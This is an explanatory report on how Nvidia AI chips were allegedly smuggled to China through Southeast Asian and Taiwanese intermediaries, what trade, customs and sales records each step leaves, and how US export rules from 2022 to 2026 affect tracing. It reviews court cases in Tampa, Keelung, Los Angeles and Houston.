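# What AI chip smuggling cases show about tracing chips through the supply chain

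## How AI servers are sold and shipped, and what records each step leaves

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, including the H100 and the newer B300. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send the most capable ones to China, and the US government has mostly refused to grant it. Chips have still reached China, and US prosecutors, journalists and researchers have described shipments through companies and ports in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere.

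Export officials use the term diversion for moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that the export rules forbid, whatever destination appears on the papers. Diversion often involves transshipment, which means sending goods through an intermediate country before their real destination. Transshipment is also common in honest trade, which is much of the reason diversion is hard to spot. Observability here means how reliably someone outside a deal can tell where chips are, how many there are and who uses them.

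Which records are available depends on who is looking. A public observer, such as a journalist or an academic researcher, has only the records that anyone can read or buy. An investigator, meaning a government body, can search premises, arrest people or compel a company to produce records. The manufacturer of the chip or the server has its own sales and repair records but no right to inspect a machine after selling it.

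### From chip maker to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it. Nvidia then sells the chips, usually on boards of eight, to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte, which add ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and a case. Larger rack systems hold 72 chips. Nvidia's order book shows how many chips each server maker bought. Each chip and each finished server also has a serial number, and the server maker can match one to the other, so someone can trace a machine from its label back to the first sale, even years later. Tracing it through later sales is possible only if the later owners also kept records.

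A large cloud company may buy directly from the server maker. Smaller buyers often go through a distributor or reseller, who may sell to another reseller. Every sale produces an order and an invoice. For controlled goods, the seller commonly also asks for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will operate the machines (the end user), where, and for what purpose (the end use). US rules require exporters to keep these records for five years and hand them over on request. But the statement is only the buyer's claim, and the server maker has records only of its own sale. When a distributor resells the server, the invoice for that sale stays in the distributor's files, possibly in a country where a US subpoena has no legal force.

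A freight forwarder, the company that arranges transport, then books the cargo. Goods this expensive usually travel by air, with an air waybill. Sea shipments use a bill of lading instead. Both documents list a shipper and a consignee, the party that takes delivery. The consignee may be a warehouse or a second forwarder, which is common in lawful trade.

The exporter or its forwarder files a customs declaration at the border. For goods leaving the United States, the declaration includes the exporter, the consignee, the country of final destination, the quantity, the value and any licence. Many AI servers never enter the United States. A server built in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia leaves a Taiwanese export declaration and a Malaysian import declaration, but no US customs record. US licence rules still apply to it, because they cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. Customs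 declarations use an international product code, and the code for AI servers also covers ordinary servers. Published trade statistics would therefore show a sudden rise in computer exports from Malaysia to China, but they would not include company names or separate AI servers from other goods under the same code.

At the data centre, the operator records the server's serial numbers in an inventory and switches it on. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need up to about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. A power contract can therefore help rule out a claim about how many servers a site is running, since a site with 2 megawatts cannot run a thousand of them at full load. It is much weaker evidence that the servers are there, because the electricity could be powering any kind of computer.

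| Step | Record | Who can read it | What a public observer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker to server maker | Order, chip serial numbers | Both companies; investigators on demand | Total revenue in company accounts |
| Server maker to distributor or buyer | Order, invoice, end-user statement, server serial number | The parties to each sale; investigators on demand | Usually nothing before a court case or a leak |
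| Freight forwarder | Air waybill or bill of lading | Shipper, forwarder, carrier, consignee, customs | Some countries' sea cargo records; rarely air cargo |
| Export customs | Export filing | The filer and the government of the country of departure | Monthly totals by product code and country |
| Import customs | Import declaration | The importer and the government of the country of arrival | The same totals; in a few countries, single entries that data firms sell |
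| Data centre | Inventory, lease, power contract | Operator, landlord, power company; local investigators | Planning papers, company announcements, satellite images |

Investigators appear in almost every row of that table, but they work for different governments, and no government has all the records. US officials can demand Nvidia's or Super Micro's sales records but need Malaysia's consent to search a warehouse there, while Malaysian officials can search the warehouse but don't have the sales records. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained about this in parliament on 1 December 2026. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the country's regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers there, and Johari had asked Washington for the customers' names. He asked how Malaysia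 could enforce American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

The admission is surprising because Malaysia does keep track of its data centres. The government has approved 117 data centre projects and ordered their operators not to deal with a group of companies on a US blacklist. Its customs service also receives a declaration for each cargo, but the declarations use a broad product code, so apparently even the government cannot use them as a register of AI chips.

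An agency may also have powers it doesn't use. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported insiders' accusations that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies held back smuggling inquiries, and that the department's own investigators turned to the FBI as cases stalled. If the insiders are right, a long gap between a shipment and a criminal charge may be due to a stalled case as much as to well-hidden cargo.

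### The US rules by date, 2022 to May 2026

Whether a shipment broke the law often depends on the day it left. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules, issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. These covered chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower data exchange, and sold them there lawfully for about a year.

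The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October, removed the data-exchange limit and so brought both chips under control. The bureau said the two rounds of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

A different part of the 2023 changes matters more for the cases in Southeast Asia. From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a licence for a sale to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which includes China. The rule applied wherever the buyer itself was located, so a sale to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence.

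In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so no company ever had to obey it.

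The Diffusion Rule caused confusion even after BIS stopped enforcing its worldwide licence requirement in May 2025. For the most powerful class of chips, the rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test into that requirement, so some exporters wondered whether the test was no longer enforced either. Quartz (2026) asked whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia could now buy high-end chips there. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test had applied throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), concluded that the pause had been narrower than some in the industry may have assumed. On BIS's reading, the test covered a seller who supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia between May 2025 and May 2026, though the seller could point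 to the confusion during that year.

BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only with a licence, which it usually refuses. On 29 September 2025, it automatically extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations (International Trade Insights, 2025). BIS suspended this rule six weeks later, on 10 November, as part of a trade deal with China, and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. A company that was off limits in October 2025 only because of its owners was therefore an acceptable customer again by mid-November.

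The second change eased sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. The best known is the H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory; the faster B300 is not included. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, but an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer in itself evidence of smuggling. Anyone who finds one has to find out when it arrived and under whose licence.

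### Why a shipment to Singapore or Malaysia could look lawful

The 2023 rules did not include Singapore or Malaysia among the destinations for which exporters needed a licence. Whether a sale there was legal depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters and what the seller knew about where the server would go next, neither of which a customs declaration reliably shows.

Suppose a server maker invoices an H100 server to a company in Singapore in mid-2024. If the company is Singaporean-owned and runs the server locally for its own business, nobody needs a licence. If it belongs to a Chinese group, the seller needs one. If it is Singaporean-owned but sends the server on to Shanghai, that second shipment needs a licence, and the original seller has also broken the rules if it knew of the plan. US regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller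 can't defend itself by deliberately not asking. If the company keeps the server in Singapore and rents it over the internet to a Chinese developer, nobody needs a licence, because BIS did not then treat renting out computing power as an export.

The order, invoice, air waybill and import declaration could be identical in all four versions. Someone watching only the first leg could at best notice that a large number of servers were going to an unfamiliar company. To find a violation, they would need the ownership records, records of the second leg or the seller's correspondence. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for US AI chips leaving or crossing its territory, but that rule applied to the second leg and did not change how US rules treated the first.

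### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS changed that position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still taking comments. BIS filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described a department scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. In its announcement, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

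Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the buyer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting colleagues. Applications are reviewed case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

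A large exclusion exempts exporters from this provision's licence requirement if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve one. Because the exclusion depends on where the buyer is headquartered, it gives no assurance about where the machines will be a year later. Its value for tracing chips depends on what exporters must report and whether anyone checks those reports afterwards.

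The other main provision covers remote use of chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely fell outside its regulations. The new rule narrows that position considerably by requiring a licence to export chips to any country if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

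"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Fewer are needed if the chips are newer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer over several linked buildings. An operator that bought its chips for a permitted purpose also needs a licence before it starts selling that much capacity to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export.

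Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, again subject to reporting. These systems choose which products to show in an online shop or which posts to show in a feed. BIS also allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster think some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements can be contested, so there may be litigation over conduct from before November as well as after it.

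The remaining provisions matter less for tracing. One leaves chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a customer in certain countries falls outside the controls. Another formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also warned that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing when governments tolerate evasion, which gives Malaysia its own reason to want Johari's list.

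The new rule should help US investigators considerably. A lawful shipment to a data centre in Malaysia now requires either a licence or, for an American buyer, a report to BIS. Before 19 November most such shipments required neither, so a smuggler's order looked like any other. Now a large delivery with no licence or report is suspicious in itself, apart from the few still under the grace period. The public will learn almost nothing from the rule, since US law keeps licence applications confidential. All the cases that have reached court so far began under the older rules.

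### Four questions for each case

Those cases differ in size, route and outcome, and four questions make them comparable.

- **Did anyone outside the deal notice the diversion?** A tip from an employee, a customs seizure and a reporter's discovery all count, but they are evidence about different observers. A seizure is no sign that a journalist could have found the same cargo.
- **How late was it?** The clock starts at the first known shipment. It stops once at the first outside sign and again at the criminal charge, which can come much later.
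- **How exactly could anyone count the chips?** A list of serial numbers is best. Invoices are nearly as good if they are genuine. A dollar value has to be divided by a guessed price, and servers with different chips in them sell for very different sums.
- **Could anyone name the end user?** Often the trail gives out at a trading company or at a city in China, and the organisation that switched the machines on stays unknown.

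The answers also vary in legal weight. A figure in an indictment is an allegation by prosecutors. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the facts in the plea, which may be fewer than those in the charge. Only a conviction at trial proves the facts a defendant disputes.

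## Checks on the buyer before the sale

A seller can notice a planned diversion while deciding whether to accept a customer. US rules don't set one procedure for this, so each company works out its own checks.

### How a seller screens a customer

Most sellers begin with the company register where the customer is based. Depending on the country, the register gives the founding date, address, directors and capital, and sometimes the owners. The seller then compares those names with government block lists. The US government combines its own lists, including the Entity List, in a free Consolidated Screening List that anyone can search online. A company can also block a customer itself, as Nvidia did with the Singapore company Megaspeed. A credit report helps show whether the customer could afford the order. The seller then obtains an end-user statement and, for a large order, may arrange a visit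 to the place where the machines are supposed to run.

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, which it calls red flags. They include a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer who offers cash for something companies normally finance, a buyer who turns down routine installation or maintenance, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added guidance specifically for AI chips and told exporters to check whether the customer was founded after the October 2022 controls and whether the data centre could show it had the power, cooling and space for the machines. A red flag doesn't prohibit a sale, but the seller has to ask about it and get a satisfactory answer. If the seller ships without one, prosecutors can use the ignored warning as evidence that it knew about the violation.

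Nvidia and Super Micro have stricter rules of their own for their most powerful machines. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) summarises how prosecutors in Taiwan described these rules in a case discussed below. A buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist of approved customers and give both companies documents on the end user and end use. The buyer may not resell the machines. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from the two companies must also inspect the site.

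When BIS has information about a customer that it doesn't want to publish, or can't wait to publish, it can send a seller an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that sales of a particular product or to a particular customer now need a licence. Unlike an addition to the Entity List, which appears in the US government's official gazette and binds everyone, a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor that got no letter may go on supplying the same customer. Most of these letters probably never become public, but some have. In September 2020 BIS wrote to US suppliers of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, warning that goods sold to it might end up in military use, and journalists obtained the letter. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia about sales of the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors within days.

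| Check | What the seller learns | Can a public observer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Founding date, address, directors, sometimes owners | Yes, in many countries for free |
| US government block lists | Whether Washington restricts sales to that party | Yes |
| Red flags | Whether the order makes sense for this buyer | Partly: the buyer's business is visible, but the terms of the order aren't |
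| Credit and payment | Whether the buyer can pay, and who is really paying | Credit reports are for sale; bank records are private |
| End-user statement | What the buyer promises | No, unless a court case or a leak reveals it |
| Site visit | Power, cooling and space | Only from outside the building |
| "Is informed" letter | That BIS requires a licence | Only if the recipient discloses it or someone leaks it |

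Even the checks that anyone can repeat require the name of a company to check. Nobody publishes a list of companies that buy AI servers, and a front company looks like thousands of other small firms until someone learns what it has ordered. A journalist can do a respectable background check in an afternoon, but only after a tip identifies the company.

### Tampa: a property company that bought AI chips

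Prosecutors allege that the owners of Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, used the company as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China without a licence. Despite its name, the company had never taken part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

The indictment charges four men, all living in the United States. Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen born in Hong Kong, and Cham Li, a Chinese national, owned and controlled Janford. Jing Chen, also a Chinese national, was in Tampa on a student visa. Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, ran an electronics company that supplied some of the chips. All four face charges of conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face money laundering charges.

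*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Ho, Li and Chen allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another US company. The chips allegedly came from Raymond's company and at least one other American supplier not named in the indictment. Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, according to techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, which quotes the indictment. In all, the four allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

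Prosecutors allege four exports, routed through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is the model before the H100, and exporters had already needed a licence to send it to China for two years. Law enforcement stopped the other two. One consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and the other of 50 separate H200s, which the government wants to confiscate.

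The charges state the number of A100s directly. The bank records alone would not have shown how many chips of each kind were bought, because the same $3.89 million in transfers may also have paid for the supercomputers and the H200s, which cost far more. Dividing the total by 400 gives about $9,700 a chip, a believable price for an A100, but this doesn't establish that the money paid only for A100s.

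Agents arrested Ho, Chen and Raymond on 19 November 2025, about 13 months after the earliest date for the first shipment. The court unsealed the indictment the same day. Officers must have noticed something before the arrests, because they interrupted the third and fourth exports, but the Justice Department didn't say in its announcement what led them to Janford. It also didn't name any recipient in China. Prosecutors wrote at length about the Chinese military's interest in such chips, which may explain why the case matters to them, but that isn't evidence of who received these 400.

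ArcaMax reported that after the first hearings, Ho, Chen and Li were in custody and Raymond was free on bond. A year later, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) still described the Janford facts as allegations. It mentions guilty pleas and judgments among the 14 defendants in the five cases but does not link any of them to the Tampa case, so it does not show how far any of the four has admitted the charges.

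Janford's name alone gave anyone who knew about its orders reason to ask why a small property firm wanted hundreds of data-centre chips. BIS's red flags describe this mismatch between a buyer's business and its order. Florida's company register, which is free to search, listed Ho as Janford's registered agent, the person who accepts legal papers on its behalf, and Li as a manager. Confirming that Janford had never closed a property deal would have taken more work.

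Raymond was best placed to question the buyer, but prosecutors say he was part of the scheme. Suppliers further up the chain would have screened Raymond's company, which looked like a much better customer on paper. The indictment describes it as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. On LinkedIn, Raymond listed a company called Bitworks, described there as a certified Nvidia cloud partner, and claimed to be chief technology officer of the AI cloud company Corvex. Corvex told Gerut that it had no part in the alleged conduct, that Raymond had been a consultant, and that it had withdrawn a job offer to him.

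The sale to Janford was also domestic. A chip sale from a company in Alabama to one in Florida needs no export licence and leaves no customs record, so an honest seller may have seen less reason to ask for an end-user statement than it would with a buyer in Kuala Lumpur.

### Keelung: 130 servers for a rented hall in Taiwan

The Taiwanese case is a harder test, since the sellers had strict rules and the buyer's story was believable. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people over servers that Super Micro had built with Nvidia's B300 chips. They released only surnames. Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports:

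- Chang, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office
- Lin and Wang, sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch
- Lu, the head of Albatron Technology, a distributor of Super Micro servers
- Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space
- Chen, the president of Flying Tiger Technology, the company that bought the servers
- Yu, the head of the customs broker Chance See International
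- a second man named Wang, the head of the trading company Long Wins

The ninth, a businessman named Ho, is accused only of helping to take money out of Albatron. Prosecutors believe another man, named Chen, actually ran Flying Tiger, but he was still wanted at the time and had not been indicted. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, called the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

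Prosecutors say the two Chens set out in February 2025 to resell AI servers at a profit. According to Newtalk's *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (2026), they took control of a company in Japan to use as a stop on the route and got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's whitelist, though prosecutors haven't disclosed how. In July they had a buyer and planned the export.

Flying Tiger's cover story was that it would run all 130 servers in space rented from Chief Telecom. Chief Telecom is a real data-centre company, which made the story plausible, but its hall had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for them. An eight-chip B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling, and a technician on the required site visit should have seen the problem. Chang allegedly knew this but emailed his superiors at Nvidia that the check was complete and asked them to approve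 the order. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that Flying Tiger lacked the money and that the payment came from a Chinese company. Super Micro agreed to the sale. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that some of the defendants allegedly backed up the cover story with fake websites, and SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* mentions a fictitious lease.

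The servers came in three deliveries, of two, 64 and 64. After the first, the original buyer could not pay, and Lu allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. For the second, Wang of Long Wins, who had heard about the servers from Wang of Super Micro, led Lu to another Chinese buyer. Around then, according to Newtalk, Super Micro's Wang hinted to Lin that he knew where the servers were going, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the profits in return for his silence. Companies rely on colleagues to notice such sales, but if prosecutors are right, Wang used what he knew to ask for a share of the profits.

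Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China. These include all 66 from the first two deliveries, 50 sent through Indonesia and 16 shipped directly. Another eight, from the third delivery, went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 in that delivery never left Taiwan. At eight chips a server, 592 B300s reached China and 448 were stopped. The authorities hold only the 56 servers, so the count of 74 presumably comes from sales and shipping records, since Taiwanese investigators probably couldn't inspect machines in China. The published accounts don't name the Chinese buyers.

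Taiwanese customs officers stopped the last 56 on their way to Japan. They noticed irregularities and asked for the permit that Taiwan requires for exports of strategic high-tech goods, according to ETtoday's *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年* (2026). SETN traced the case to a drug investigation and credited Taiwan's coast guard with solving it. Both accounts could be true if the drug investigation led officers to cargo that customs had already questioned. Neither outlet credits the sellers' screening with first discovering the smuggling.

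Prosecutors made their first searches on 20 May 2026, at most ten months after the first server could have left, and brought charges three months later. Press reports published between the searches and the charges show how unreliable an early count can be. *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* (Lin, Yang and Chung) reported in June that the May search had found 50 sets of servers with "GB300" chips. The indictment lists 56 servers with B300s. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for rack systems of 72 chips, so a reader who took the June report literally could have counted 3,600 chips when there were about 450.

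The dollar figures are also unclear. Prosecutors put the illicit gain from the 74 servers at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 each. The June report had valued the smuggled chips at about $22 million. The figures are close enough that they may be the same sum, described once as the value of the goods and once as the gain from reselling them. Anyone estimating the number of servers from that sum would need to know whether it was the value or the gain.

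Prosecutors want the maximum of five years for Chang, Lin and both Wangs, three years for Tsai and Chen, and 18 months for Yu. They asked for another six years for Lin over the Albatron money, about NT$39 million that the company paid on four false invoices. Lu and Ho confessed, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. Newtalk reports their confessions together with the invoice charges, so it is less certain how much Lu has admitted about the exports. Everything here about the other defendants is an allegation.

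### Would stricter screening have stopped these sales?

More searches of registers and block lists would probably have made little difference. In Tampa, such a search could have caught the front company, but only if the supplier wanted to catch it. In Keelung, the buyer was already on Nvidia's approved list and the data centre was real. A careful outsider with every public record on Flying Tiger and Chief Telecom might well have approved the sale. The problem was that one hall lacked spare power, and the person who was supposed to report this allegedly lied.

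Other checks might have worked. Nvidia could have sent someone with no stake in the sale to inspect the hall. ETtoday reported that Super Micro staff were suspected of earning performance bonuses from the deal, which is a good reason not to rely on the sales side for this check. Either company could also have asked Chief Telecom in writing how much power it had reserved for Flying Tiger, though not through Tsai, who was allegedly involved. Because the deliveries were staggered, someone could have visited after the second one, when 66 servers should have been running. Prosecutors say all 66 went to China. Whoever received the payment could have asked why a Chinese company was paying for servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan.

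These checks take sellers time and lose them some honest customers, and a determined insider could get around some of them. They would still have made the alleged scheme harder, because Chang's email would no longer have been enough.

The sellers say they follow the law and cannot see what happens beyond their first customer. The Keelung prosecutors lent them some support, writing that the defendants were "fully aware" of the two companies' "rigorous internal control procedures", as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The breach of trust charge also makes the employers the injured party. Super Micro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors in Singapore have also treated server suppliers as the victims in a fraud case over false statements about end users.

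The argument is good for the Tampa case. Nvidia had no obvious way to see a sale between a distributor's company in Alabama and a property firm in Florida, and it is hard for Nvidia to enforce a resale ban against buyers it has never heard of. The argument is much weaker for Keelung, where the false information was about the first customer, at a site the companies' own rules required them to visit. An Nvidia manager allegedly vouched for that information. Even if Nvidia was the manager's victim, it may have given the manager too much say over the check.

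Others have criticised the companies' screening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly faulted Super Micro's compliance programme before any Nvidia employee came under suspicion (何, 2026, *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*). By October, US officials were reportedly pointing to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer reporting to Huang and the board (EconoTimes). That could help in a case like Keelung if the officer's staff inspect the sites themselves, but much less if they only read the sales team's emails.

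## Shipping papers and transshipment

After a seller accepts a buyer, the servers go to a freight forwarder, and most of the paperwork from then on describes crates. In three US cases, two near Los Angeles and one centred on Houston, prosecutors have described that paperwork in enough detail to compare it with the crates' alleged contents and final destinations.

### What the papers contain

The exporter or its forwarder must file Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System, a US customs database, for most goods worth $2,500 or more and for licensed goods of any value. O'Neill (2025) explains these rules in *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS special agent's sworn statement in the Houston case, and notes that knowingly filing false information is a crime. But customs officers can't open every crate, and most cargo is allowed to leave based on what the filer declared.

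The filing includes a product code from the Harmonized System, which customs services use worldwide. The first six digits are international, and the United States adds four more. A complete AI server usually falls under 8471.50, which also covers ordinary servers, such as those that run a shop's website. A board of AI chips without the rest of the server may fall under 8473.30, for computer parts, and a loose chip under 8542.31, for processors. None of these codes depends on the chip's model or speed.

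The declared value is a better clue. Few ordinary servers cost $280,000 each, so an official with access to individual filings could search for prices like that. The government publishes only monthly totals, so the public can't do the same search.

Exporters also use an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, which does depend on technical characteristics. An official can learn from a correct ECCN that the goods are controlled, but can rarely identify the chip from it. O'Neill lists the H100 and the H200 under the same number, 4A090.a. The older A100 has three numbers, depending on whether it is a loose module, part of a board of eight, or inside a Super Micro server.

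The bill of lading or air waybill gives the number of packages, their weight, the consignee and the shipper's description, which may be truthful even if it only says "computer equipment". A packing list can be much more precise, with model names and sometimes serial numbers, but it normally stays with the cargo and the companies handling it.

The US paper trail usually ends with the consignee named in the export filing. If a forwarder in Kuala Lumpur sends the crate on to Hong Kong, it can issue a new invoice and book a new waybill with itself as the shipper. Nobody files Electronic Export Information for that second journey. Linking the two journeys requires matching serial numbers or, less reliably, weights, quantities and dates across both sets of papers. Commercial customs databases can supply some of the missing records, but only for some countries.

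### Los Angeles: valid-looking papers for Singapore and Malaysia

In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting AI chips to China without a licence, allegedly through ALX Solutions, their company in El Monte, California. *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, puts the value of the chips at tens of millions of dollars and the period at October 2022 to July 2025. The chips included the H100, according to court documents seen by the BBC (*Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*).

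Prosecutors count at least 21 shipments, the last in December 2024, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. EconoTimes reports that the papers appeared valid when the goods left because neither destination required a licence at the time. Prosecutors do not claim that the crates went anywhere other than to the forwarders. The consignees named on the papers therefore seem to have been accurate but nearly useless for tracing the chips, because forwarders are ordinary consignees and never the end users.

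The false statements were about customers and goods. Tech.az's *U.S. Department of Justice Charges ALX Solutions for Illegal Export* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, and that the orders declared customers in Singapore and Japan. Prosecutors also allege that the December 2024 shipment had a false label. Confusingly, they say the label falsely described the GPUs as "subject to federal laws and regulations", although the GPUs did need a licence for China. They presumably mean that the label put the goods in a less restricted class.

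The payments revealed a mismatch that the shipping papers alone could not. ALX received no money from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Third-party payments to a trading company can be innocent, but here the mismatch allegedly extended across the whole business. A few days before the arrests, agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. To prove that the pair knew what they were doing, prosecutors need evidence like the messages they say they found on the phones, which discussed sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

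If the first shipment left in October 2022, as the start of the alleged period suggests, the charge came almost three years later. When prosecutors announced the case, they did not explain how they first noticed ALX, and they named no end user in China. A reporter checking the company register could have seen that ALX was founded shortly after the 2022 controls, which is one of the warning signs BIS later listed, but would have needed the bank records to see who was paying. Neither defendant had entered a plea at the time of the announcement, so the prosecutors' claims were still allegations.

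### Houston: Nvidia boards under an invented name

In the Houston case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Two other men deny their part in the case. The court papers stayed sealed until December, when the Justice Department announced the investigation as Operation Gatekeeper. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

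The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from Hsu's plea agreement and other filings. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 eight-chip H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or $22,500 for each of the 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

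Hsu's next order was for 300 boards worth $55.6 million. This time he told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand, though a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, had wired him the deposit money two days before he paid it. He tried to export the first part of the order through Atlanta in February 2025, and BIS agents detained it. The detention, about three months after the first boards left, is the earliest known sign of the smuggling to anyone outside the scheme. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork.

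The published dollar figures for Hsu's part measure different things. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The agents' complaints against the other two men put Hsu's purchases at $60 million or more. The plea agreement covers just over 7,000 chips, so the average price was about $23,000. At that price, $50 million would have bought roughly 2,200 chips, less than a third of the number in the plea agreement.

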